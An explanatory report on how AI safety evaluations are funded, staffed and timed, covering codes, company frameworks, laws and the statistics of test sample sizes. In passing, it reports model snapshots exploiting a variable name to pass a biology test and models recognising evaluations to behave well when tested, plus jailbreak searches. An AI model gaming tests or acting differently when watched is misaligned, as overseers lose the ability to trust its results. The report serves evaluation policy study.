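# Who pays for AI safety evaluation, and how its budgets are set

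## What a safety evaluation is, and what it means to budget for one

A safety evaluation measures whether an AI system can do something harmful, whether it tends to, or whether its safeguards hold. Frontier developers, the companies that build general-purpose AI models at or near the state of the art, run these evaluations before and after they release a model. Government institutes, non-profit organisations and private security firms run them too. Evaluations typically cover help with biological or chemical weapons, computer break-ins, and models that deceive the people operating them. An evaluation budget is the money, staff, computing power and calendar time set aside for this work.

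The size of that budget affects what a result means. A test can show that a dangerous ability exists, but if it finds none, a better prompt, a longer run or a more skilled tester might still have found one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that the worst thing an evaluation uncovers is only a lower bound on the worst the system can do. Readers therefore need to know how much effort went into the search to interpret a test that found nothing.

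Evaluation methods differ a good deal in the time and money they take. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, described its methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before it changed its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025. Automated question sets are at the cheap end, with a second language model grading the answers against a rubric written by specialists. Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. In expert red teaming, specialists spend hours or days trying to get harmful help from the model, and usually get through each scenario only once. Human uplift studies, the slowest method, compare how well people do a task with the model's help and with ordinary tools such as internet search. AISI warned against drawing strong conclusions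 from the automated tests alone, since they do not resemble the way people use a model.

### Evaluation, verification, validation and audit

One example of an evaluation is SecureBio's measurement of how GPT-6 Astra, a model from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, responds to harmful and harmless requests. Before releasing the model in September 2026, OpenAI gave a safeguarded version to SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks. SecureBio found that this version refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and their results.

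Verification starts from a claim. If OpenAI had published the 82.9% first and SecureBio had repeated the test to check it, SecureBio would have been verifying the figure. Brundage and colleagues use the word this way, to mean confirming that a specific claim, commitment or property is true. Engineers usually use it more narrowly, to mean checking that a system matches its specification.

Validation is checking that a system is fit for its intended use. A model could be verified to refuse exactly the share of requests that its specification demands and still be unfit for public release, because its fitness would also depend on which requests are in the sixth it does not refuse. SecureBio noted, when it tested an earlier OpenAI model, that the answers that get past the safeguards vary substantially in risk.

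AI companies do not use these terms very consistently. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, acknowledged in its report on third-party assessments that other industries have established standards for verification and validation, but it left matching its vocabulary to theirs for a later publication.

An audit is broader than an evaluation. The auditor checks a developer's systems, practices and claims against a standard, using non-public information such as training records, internal test results and interviews with staff. Most outside work on frontier models today falls short of this. Brundage and colleagues describe it as mainly measurement with little verification, and they partly blame the companies, whose safety claims are often too vague to confirm or refute.

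Any of these activities can be done internally, by the developer's own employees, or by an outside evaluator, an organisation separate from the developer. Internal teams know the model and can see everything, but their employer wants to ship the product. Outside evaluators have less at stake in the answer but usually see much less. Most get only black-box access, which means they can send the model questions and read its replies but can't see its internal workings. An outside evaluator is also not necessarily a check on the developer. The Frontier Model Forum lists several functions for outside assessors, including supplementing the developer's staff with expertise or extra hands during busy periods, and an evaluator in that role is closer to a contractor than to an inspector.

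### One release, from training to system card

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and described the testing the same day, in detail in the system card and briefly in its *Safety overview* (2026). The testing followed stages fairly typical of a large release, but on an unusual scale.

Developers save snapshots of a model as it trains and test them before training has finished. On Astra, this exposed a fault in a biology test. The model had to find the proteins that would bind to a target and was not told that each question had only one, but some snapshots worked this out from a variable name in the test software. OpenAI retired the test. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI also paused some of the training for two weeks to harden its infrastructure, after an incident with other models had affected systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

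The next gate came before Astra became generally available inside OpenAI as a coding assistant. The model had to pass tests of whether it stays within its instructions, and then went through a period of restricted use. This kind of gate is recent. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first used one for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners in April 2026. After a 24-hour internal review, it opened an early version to staff on February 24, about six weeks before the system card appeared.

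The main body of capability tests and expert trials came next. Some were automated, such as a test in which the model had to turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, and others needed people. OpenAI compares the model's score on 156 questions about faulty laboratory procedures with the scores of 12 biologists with doctorates, and it surveyed 14 outside experts to decide what score on three newer biology tests should cause concern. In one trial, security specialists watched Astra attack a web browser without giving it any hints. It succeeded after 29 hours, but the specialists then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They had it attack the official release, which took another 12 hours.

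Outside evaluators also tested Astra before its release. SecureBio tested several versions, including a "helpful-only" one that OpenAI had not trained to refuse, which shows more of what the underlying model can do. Irregular, a security company, gave Astra 226 tasks that involved finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, and it solved 86. Four more private organisations tried to bypass the safeguards. The time between an evaluator's first access and the release is called the pre-deployment window, and much of the dispute over outside testing is about its length.

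Schedules also need time for retesting, which planners can easily forget. OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) found new ones that elicited help with developing attacks. The company added countermeasures, then had to test them and retest every old jailbreak in case the changes had reopened a weakness. Outside evaluators can miss this stage, in which case they have evaluated a version that nobody will use. With an earlier model, GPT-5.5, OpenAI said it had fixed a problem and that its own external testing campaigns confirmed the fix, but AISI was unable to test the final configuration properly, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

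The results on Astra's safeguards went into an internal report, which an advisory group used to make a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decided that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. Within three weeks of publication, OpenAI had clarified the limits of its alignment tests and corrected a set of health scores that came from a misconfigured run.

### The four parts of a budget

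Money is the most familiar part of an evaluation budget, and it pays for much of the rest, such as salaries, specialists' fees and rented computers. Later sections cover what particular evaluations cost, but we first need to know where money stops being useful.

Evaluation staff are scarce, and more funding relieves the shortage only slowly. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the organisations dedicated to outside safety evaluation of frontier AI employ a few hundred people full-time in total. Someone needs years of training to judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work in a laboratory.

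Computing power determines how many attempts an evaluation can make. OpenAI estimates that one measured portion of its automated jailbreak search on Astra took 200,000 GPU-hours, counted in units of the A100, an older Nvidia chip. That is almost 23 years of work for one such chip, or a little over eight days for a thousand. The estimate includes the computing used to generate the attacked model's answers, but not the computing used by the models attacking it. Outsiders generally have a fraction of a developer's computing power, and to test an unreleased model they also depend on the developer's interface, which may cap the number of questions per hour. A hypothetical test of 50,000 questions, capped at 500 an hour, would take 100 hours, or just over four days, and a larger grant would not shorten it.

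Calendar time is the part of the budget that outside evaluators control least. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that access before release ranged from none to more than 20 business days. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, AISI and the non-profit Apollo Research had less than a week. Longer access also takes up the time of the developer's employees, who have to supervise the outsiders, and may delay the launch.

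Suppose an evaluator has the money for a month-long study but only three days of access to a model before its release. AISI's early plan for its own work divided evaluations into tiers. The lightest tier, with automated tests only, took a few days to run, and one to two weeks including the time to check the results and write them up. The middle tier added some manual probing by experts and took one to two weeks. The heaviest, with full expert red teaming and possibly an uplift study, took several weeks. In three days, our evaluator can therefore finish running the lightest tier, perhaps without time to check the results properly, and the rest of its money goes unspent. It could continue testing the public version after the release, but by then the developer has made its decision, and as Charnock and colleagues note, the safeguards on a public product can hide what the underlying model can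 do.

An evaluator can partly substitute one of the four for another. More chips shorten a search that can be split into independent attempts, such as looking for jailbreaks. Staff can also do some of the work before the window opens. AISI designed its experiments and drafted its reports before it received a model, and it considered running most tests on an earlier, similar model, though it regarded how similar the two must be as an open scientific question. These measures save days, but they don't help much with a study in which volunteers need weeks to learn a task, or with a fault in the test software that appears only after hours of running and forces the evaluator to start over. Past a certain point, the scarcest of the four limits how much testing happens, and adding more of the other three doesn't increase it.

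### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

Six kinds of payer come up in practice or in proposals:

- The developer pays for its internal evaluations and sometimes for outside ones, in cash or in API credits, which are free or subsidised use of its models.
- A philanthropist gives an evaluator a grant, usually for its general work and not for the test of one model.
- A government spends public money, for instance through an institute such as AISI.
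- An insurer that covers a developer against losses pays for an assessment so that it can set the premium.
- A customer, most likely a company in a regulated or high-stakes industry, pays for evidence about a model it means to rely on.
- A pooled fund collects money from several companies, and an independent body spends it and picks the evaluators.

Private evaluators currently get most of their money from the first two sources, according to Brundage and colleagues. They discuss the alternatives but decline to recommend one because there is so little evidence on how well each works.

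Who pays for an evaluation is a separate question from who chooses the evaluator and who decides what the public gets to read. Under "developer pays", the company being evaluated both chooses and pays its evaluator. But a charity-funded evaluator may take no money from a developer and still need its permission to test an unreleased model, which leaves the choice largely with the company. Brundage and colleagues think this dependence can put quiet pressure on evaluators to avoid findings that might lose them access to the next model. Conversely, companies could supply all the money in a pooled fund and have no say in who tests them.

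Whether an evaluation's results are published usually depends on a contract. Developers and evaluators negotiate each one separately and in confidence, and the developer has considerable influence over the timing, the scope and what is published. Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors, while Irregular and METR, a non-profit that studies how far models can act on their own, have published their own accounts of some tests. METR has also read the full version of a developer's safety document and then stated publicly whether the cuts in the released version were reasonable. The developer still controlled the text, but an outside party could also comment on what had been removed.

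## What ethics codes, company policies and laws say about how much testing is enough

Almost every ethics code, company policy and law on AI safety calls for testing or assumes it, but almost none specifies how much. The main exception is a sentence in a European code of practice that gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most evaluations. This wording is much weaker than a legal minimum, though people sometimes quote the figure as one.

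### Codes for individual professionals

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, uses the strongest language. In its *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct*, ACM (2018) tells computing professionals to give "comprehensive and thorough evaluations of computer systems and their impacts" and to take "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning. It also tells them that if a system's future risks can't be reliably predicted, they should reassess the system frequently while it is in use, or not deploy it.

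ACM does not define "thorough", and it describes its code as a basis for ethical decisions, not an algorithm for making them. The code does say that professionals who work on systems that have become part of society's infrastructure must ensure that proper standards of care are developed where they are missing. This suggests that "thorough" has no settled meaning yet. ACM can take remedial action against members who break the code, but companies that develop AI are not members, and engineers can work at them without joining ACM.

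The IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics*, which it wrote with ACM for software engineers in the late 1990s, is more practical. Engineers must ensure "adequate testing, debugging, and review", and may approve software only if they have a "well-founded belief" that it is safe and passes "appropriate tests". The code doesn't specify how much testing is adequate, but two other clauses require engineers and their managers to ensure "realistic quantitative estimates" of a project's cost, schedule and staffing, and to state how uncertain the estimates are. They must also make significant trade-offs between quality, cost and schedule clear to the employer and the client. If an engineer who follows the code estimates that an evaluation needs four weeks and a manager allows one, the engineer leaves a record of the gap.

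IEEE, the engineering society to which the Computer Society belongs, has a general code that doesn't mention testing. Its members agree to put public safety first, to disclose dangers promptly, and to be honest and realistic in claims based on the available data. An engineer could break that last promise by calling a model safe after a very light test, but the promise doesn't require any particular amount of testing.

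NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, adopted a code of ethics in April 2023 that sets expectations for researchers who submit papers. When the programme committee flags a concern, ethics reviewers examine the paper for risks, including safety and security risks, and can recommend mitigations before acceptance. A company that releases a model without submitting a paper does not go through this review.

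### Pledges and company frameworks

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Under the principles, AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their life, and the people responsible should manage risk systematically at each stage. The principles are not binding and do not set an amount of testing.

In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". They also promised to assign "sufficient resources" to keeping the commitments. This is the closest thing to a budget rule in any of the international pledges, but the companies did not define the phrase and created no body to enforce it.

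The companies' own safety frameworks have contained numbers, mostly about how often to test, but three companies with similar technology and similar worries chose different intervals. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, called for evaluations whenever a model's effective compute (its training computation, adjusted for gains in efficiency) grew fourfold, and every three months to catch improvements made after training. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, later that year, called for them at every doubling. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning.

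Later versions mostly moved away from these figures. Anthropic lengthened its three months to six in October 2024, and its February 2026 version relies on risk reports every three to six months. In 2025 OpenAI dropped the doubling rule in favour of testing each frontier model it plans to release, and Google DeepMind replaced its multiples with evaluation at regular intervals. None of these frameworks has fixed how many hours a test must run, how many people must work on it or what share of a budget it gets. Under Anthropic's 2024 version, however, its researchers should have enough resources to approximate what a realistic attacker could get out of the model.

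### The laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns some of these company promises into legal duties. A large frontier developer, roughly one that has revenue above $500 million and uses very large amounts of computing power to train models, must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company assesses catastrophic risks and uses third parties to do so, but each company decides how much testing to promise. With each new frontier model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

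Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its penalties are higher than California's, at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, but neither law sets a minimum amount of testing.

The EU's AI Act regulates the testing itself. Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, to evaluate them with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing such as red teaming. Providers have had these duties since August 2, 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could begin enforcing them a year later. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide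 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also doesn't specify how much testing is enough, so providers have to turn to the Code of Practice for that.

### What the EU Code requires

The Code is a voluntary way of showing compliance with the Act. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the reward for signing as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code complies with the Act. The wording of the Code's objectives is more cautious, stating that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

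The safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires a company's management bodies to oversee the allocation of resources to the people responsible for systemic risk. Those resources must include staff, money, computing power and access to information, in amounts "appropriate" to the risk. This covers three of the four parts of an evaluation budget, and an appendix on model evaluations covers the fourth, time.

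Under the same appendix, the evaluation team should combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular risk. Indicative qualifications include a relevant doctorate, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or three years of work in the field. The drafters give no headcount, but the team must have "adequate" computing budgets, staffing and engineering support. There should be enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and enough engineering time to check the results for software bugs and refusals that would make the model seem less capable than it is. An inspector could judge a budget against these purposes even without a figure. For example, a computing budget would be inadequate if a test crashed halfway and the team lacked the computing power to run it again.

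The standard for effort works in a similar way. Evaluators must be at least as able as the relevant misusers to elicit dangerous behaviour from the model. If the scenario is a well-funded criminal group attacking a bank, a few afternoons of prompting would hardly be enough. But the developer decides which attackers are relevant, because it writes the scenarios.

Outside evaluators are the default. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test the model before release as well as their own staff, and must give them adequate access, information, time and other resources. There are two exceptions:

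- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed. It must score no higher than the earlier model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the company must see no new way for it to cause harm.
- The company searched early and failed to appoint qualified evaluators. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

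For the second exception, the drafters suggest a public call for evaluators but set no condition on the fee. In principle, a company could offer too little, find nobody and rely on the exception, though it would have to justify this in its report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. More generally, a signatory must supply outside evaluators with resources, but the Code does not specify who pays their salaries or who picks them. The developer appoints them and explains its choice afterwards.

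After release, signatories must also give an "adequate number" of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. With free access, a small non-profit doesn't have to pay to use the model, but it still has to pay its staff.

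AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* welcomes the outside-evaluation rule as a response to longstanding concerns about the companies. The rule improves on the Seoul pledge, which only required companies to consider outside results "as appropriate".

### The 20 business days

Signatories must give evaluation teams time to "competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" their evaluations. The appropriate amount of time depends on the risk, the evaluation method and how new the method is. The text gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods.

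A shorter period is therefore not automatically a breach, because "for example" makes the figure an illustration and "most" allows exceptions. A new method or an unusual risk could also need more time. The rule covers the developer's own team and, through the section on outside evaluators, outsiders too. It applies to the full assessment that a company carries out before releasing a model or after a major change, not to the lighter checks during training.

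The 20-day period covers design and analysis, which a team can partly do without the model, so the rule doesn't clearly require 20 days of access. A separate point deals with access. A company could argue that an evaluator who spent ten days preparing, five days testing the model and five days writing up had its 20 days. The wording doesn't rule this out, although the company would still have to show that five days of access were adequate.

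Charnock and colleagues first write that the Code "states" that 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, which is accurate. Later in the same discussion, they write that it "requires" signatories to provide 20 business days, which is too strong. The appendix also suggests 20 business days for the public call for evaluators, a separate period that readers can easily confuse with the first.

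The table compares the texts. For the companies it uses the framework versions of 2025 and 2026 described above.

| Text | Amount of testing | Period | Staffing level | Payer | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM code | No ("thorough") | No | No | No | Remedial action against members |
| IEEE Computer Society code | No ("adequate") | No, but engineers must estimate schedules | No, but engineers must estimate staffing | No | None in the code |
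| IEEE code | No | No | No | No | None in the code |
| NeurIPS code | No | No | No | No | Reviewers can recommend changes to a paper |
| OECD principles | No | No | No | No | None |
| Seoul commitments | No ("sufficient resources") | No | No | No | None |
| Anthropic framework | No | Reports every 3–6 months | No | No | Only through state law |
| OpenAI framework | No | No | No | No | Only through state law |
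| Google DeepMind framework | No | Regular intervals | No | No | Only through state law |
| California SB 53 | No | No length of test | No | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | No | No length of test | No | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | No ("state of the art") | No | No | No | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU Code of Practice | No ("adequate") | 20 business days, as an example | Qualifications but no headcount | Developer supplies resources; no rule on fees | None of its own; the Act's fines apply |

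### A three-day test under each text

Suppose a developer finishes a model that is clearly more capable than its last one. With no outsiders involved, it spends three working days testing whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, finds nothing alarming and releases it.

Under the ACM code, somebody could complain about an ACM member who led the work. The code gives no figure for comparison, so ACM would have to judge whether three days of testing can be "thorough". The software engineering code would support a stronger complaint if the engineers had estimated that the job needed a month, because whoever approved the release would then have trouble showing a well-founded belief that the model was safe. The IEEE code would matter only if someone overstated the results or hid a danger. NeurIPS would have a role only if the developer submitted a paper. A critic could quote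 the OECD principles, but they provide no procedure for complaints.

Critics could cite the Seoul commitments to publicly accuse the company of providing insufficient resources. The company could answer that it had assessed the risk before deployment, as it promised, and nobody is responsible for deciding who is right. If the company's own framework required only that it test each new model, the framework would be no stricter, because the company did test the model.

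In California, the result depends on what the company promised in its published framework. If it promised four weeks of biological testing, the three-day test is a violation and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If it promised only "appropriate evaluations", the same test is probably lawful, provided the company describes it truthfully. A company that publishes a precise commitment therefore takes on a legal risk that vaguer competitors avoid, which gives lawyers a reason to keep numbers out of the framework. The RAISE Act will create the same incentive in New York.

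The developer would have most to explain in the EU. If it has signed the Code, three days is 15% of the 20-day example period, for a more capable model and a risk that the Code names. The developer could argue that it was reusing tests it had already designed and debugged. That might justify a shorter period, but probably not one this short, and it would not excuse the absence of outside evaluators. The AI Office would also learn of the short evaluation, because signatories must send it a report describing the access and resources they gave to their own teams and to outsiders, with at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. Any fine would be for breaching the Act, so the Commission would have to argue that the evaluation fell short of Article 55. Missing the 20 days would be evidence for that, but not an offence in itself.

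If the new model is a minor update that scores no higher than its predecessor on any relevant test, the Code would not require outside evaluators and would let the developer reuse the parts of the old assessment that still apply, so three days might well be enough.

### Why drafters write "adequate"

The drafters' first reason for avoiding fixed quantities is that systems differ, as the minor update shows. A testing period that suits a new frontier model would be wasteful for a small revision, and an uplift study needs far more time than automated tests. The Code therefore ties the degree of scrutiny to the size of the risk and allows simpler compliance for small companies.

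Fixed numbers can also become outdated. The AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter say they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to these obligations. They warn that the threshold may soon stop picking out the most advanced models, because estimates suggest that hundreds of models will exceed it within a few years. Similarly, a fixed testing period of 20 days might become generous if automation improves, or far too short if models can work unattended for weeks.

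The third reason is that minimums can become ceilings. If the law requires 20 days, a manager who is asked for 40 can reply that the company already complies. This is plausible, but nobody can check it on frontier AI yet, since none of these texts contains a binding minimum. Days are also a poor measure of effort, because 20 days could mean two people running one test or 30 people running a hundred. Charnock and colleagues add that a model may change so much during a 20-day window that outside testers end up testing a version too different from the one the company releases.

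The EU Code's drafters considered numerical targets and decided against them. The first draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", The Decoder reported. By March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had no key performance indicators to measure whether a company was meeting each commitment, and it said not to expect any in the final version. The drafters had strengthened the reporting duties instead. The final chapter says little about the length of a test beyond the 20-day example.

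Critics answer that nobody can be shown to have broken a rule like this. The Code's glossary does not help much. It defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. It defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of these models accept as best at the time, so if every provider tests for a week, a week could fairly be called best practice. Charnock and colleagues try to make "appropriate" more specific by matching the three standards to three levels of access, from black-box access with minimal information to full access with comprehensive information, but the word still covers all three levels.

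The preamble to the software engineering code includes both sides of this dispute. It favours thoughtful judgement over "blind reliance on detailed regulations", but also warns that without details "the aspirations can become high-sounding but empty".

I think the critics are right about the professional codes and the Seoul pledge, and only partly right about the EU. Vague legal standards can work. Courts have applied "reasonable care" to doctors and drivers for generations, and their decisions gave the phrase its meaning. But this requires facts about what people did and an authority to rule on them, preferably in public, and AI testing has been short of both. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, giving each topic 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive. The reports averaged 0.35 on the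 evaluators' access and resources. Thirteen scored zero, so their readers could not tell whether the testing had taken three days or three months. The average was 0.15 on how the evaluators were chosen and paid, and only three reports scored above zero.

Those reports predate the Code, whose reporting duties should help, at least for the regulator. The public may benefit less, because signatories have to publish only a summary of the report, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office could therefore settle on a meaning of "adequate" that outsiders never see. The companies will also have a say in that meaning. According to the European Commission, signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the Code coherently.

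Much then depends on whether the AI Office has enough skilled people to challenge a developer's account of its own testing. The chairs and vice-chairs wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They also called for regular reviews of the chapter, for example every two years, which would be a chance to replace the 20-day example if it proves wrong.

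## How many tests a safety claim needs, and what they cost

Drafters write "adequate" partly because no single amount of testing suits every system. But at least for automated tests, a tester who states how rare a failure has to be can use simple statistics to calculate the minimum number of runs. Multiplying that number by the price of a run gives a minimum budget.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model does something harmful in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the chances in the next. A single run is clean with probability 1 − p, and n runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. After seeing n clean runs, the tester wants to know how large p could be before such a result becomes implausible. The usual cut-off is a probability of 5%, which gives the equation:

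(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and therefore:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. The 95% means that if the true rate were higher than 1 in 100, fewer than 5% of such tests would come out clean. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

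A planner can also start with a target failure rate and use the rule to work out how many runs it requires and what they would cost. At an illustrative $5 a run, bounding the failure rate at 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure and costs about $150,000. Bounding it at 1 in a million takes about 3 million such runs and costs about $15 million. Rates this low matter for a popular product, because a model that fails once in a million requests and answers 100 million a day fails 100 times a day.

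Both budgets assume that no run fails. If one of the 30,000 does, the tester needs about 47,000 runs in total, with no more failures, to support the same claim. If the developer fixes the model instead, the earlier runs tested a different model, so strictly the count restarts from zero. A developer that pays for every extra run and is waiting to launch has a reason to stop early.

The classic form of this argument comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, in which Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove themselves safe. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their cars were no deadlier, developers would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5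 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and minor crashes are much more common, so a few million miles could be enough for those. AI testers can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so they run out of money before time.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same statistics to published safety benchmarks. The widely cited AdvBench has 520 harmful requests. If a model refuses all of them, we can be 95% confident that its harm rate is below about 1 in 174. A model that gives a harmful answer once in every 1,000 requests would still get a perfect score 59% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a model that does so once in every 100. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic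 ones.

The number of tests needed also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and that the model is initially as likely to be safe as unsafe. This regulator needs 915 clean results to decide between a harm rate of 1 in 100 and half that, and 92,097 to decide between 1 in 10,000 and half that.

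### What breaks the calculation

Test runs are rarely independent. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the rest. The standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts from each template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 30,000 runs in the example then count as about 8,800 independent runs, and supporting the claim costs $510,000 instead of $150,000. Kaur warns that this correction is only approximate, but there is no doubt that correlated results raise the number of runs needed.

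Language models answer with some randomness, so one safe answer doesn't show that a model will always answer that prompt safely. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) ran every prompt 100 times at each setting. Even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, about 5.5% of the answers were failures, but estimates based on only a few samples were close to zero. Testers therefore need both varied prompts and repeats of each prompt, and have to report the two separately. According to Kaur, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response worse than a fixed refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers can't work out how often an individual response was harmful.

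Human red teaming needs yet another way of counting trials. Kaur counts 100 prompts from an expert as one trial if the expert adjusts each to the model's last reply. One good trial can still be strong evidence. Suppose an expert's campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 harmless answers to fixed prompts in a test of whether the model's harm rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. To check the 90% figure, testers have to try the campaign on a model that they know has the dangerous ability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost none report the success rate.

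More runs don't help if the tests are unlike real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 queries that people had sent to chatbots. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Those queries came mostly from ordinary users, and attackers' requests might look more like the benchmarks. Either way, the 3/n bound applies only to the mix of requests in the test. If a model fails only on a kind of request that the testers left out, even three million runs without a failure put no limit on how often it will fail in public use.

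The same is true if the model recognises the test. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in July 2026 that models were learning to tell when evaluators were testing them, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. A model that behaves well whenever it notices a test could pass any number of tests. Money for this problem is better spent on making tests more realistic than on running them more times.

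### Ways to need fewer runs

For ordinary software, engineers can replace some testing with proof. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion by testing alone would take about three billion runs without a failure. If engineers can prove that a program works in all but a thousandth of the cases it will meet, they only have to sample the remainder, which takes three million runs. Nobody can yet prove anything comparable about how a large language model will respond to most requests.

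Testing by stages is more promising for AI agents, because their tasks take many steps. Suppose an agent could do serious damage only by getting past three safeguards in turn. About 400 clean runs at each safeguard would show that the agent gets past it less than 1% of the time, and multiplying the three bounds gives one in a million. This takes about 1,200 runs instead of 3 million. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) uses this kind of method, which goes back to work on rare events in 1951. The method is weaker at the later stages. If the agent never gets past the first safeguard, the tester has to place it beyond that point artificially and guess what it would have known and done by then.

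### What an audit costs

Outside audits cover more than behaviour testers can count. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, and gave a rough price for each.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What the audit could catch | Estimated price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Replies from several versions of a model, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | $300,000–$600,000 |
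| AAL-2, moderate | Several months | Also samples of training and test logs, records of decisions, and staff in several departments | Careless practices and selective reporting of good results | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, and any process or decision | Most concealment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also the computing hardware, with surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year |

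They give these prices "with very high uncertainty", and the two highest levels share one estimate because nobody has done an audit at either level. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

At $5 a run, the price of an AAL-1 audit would pay for 60,000 to 120,000 automated tests, enough to bound a failure rate at between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 40,000. But the tests wouldn't show whether the company follows its own release procedure. An auditor can check that at AAL-2, so a developer that wants to support both kinds of claim has to pay for an audit as well as the tests.

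### What agent benchmarks cost

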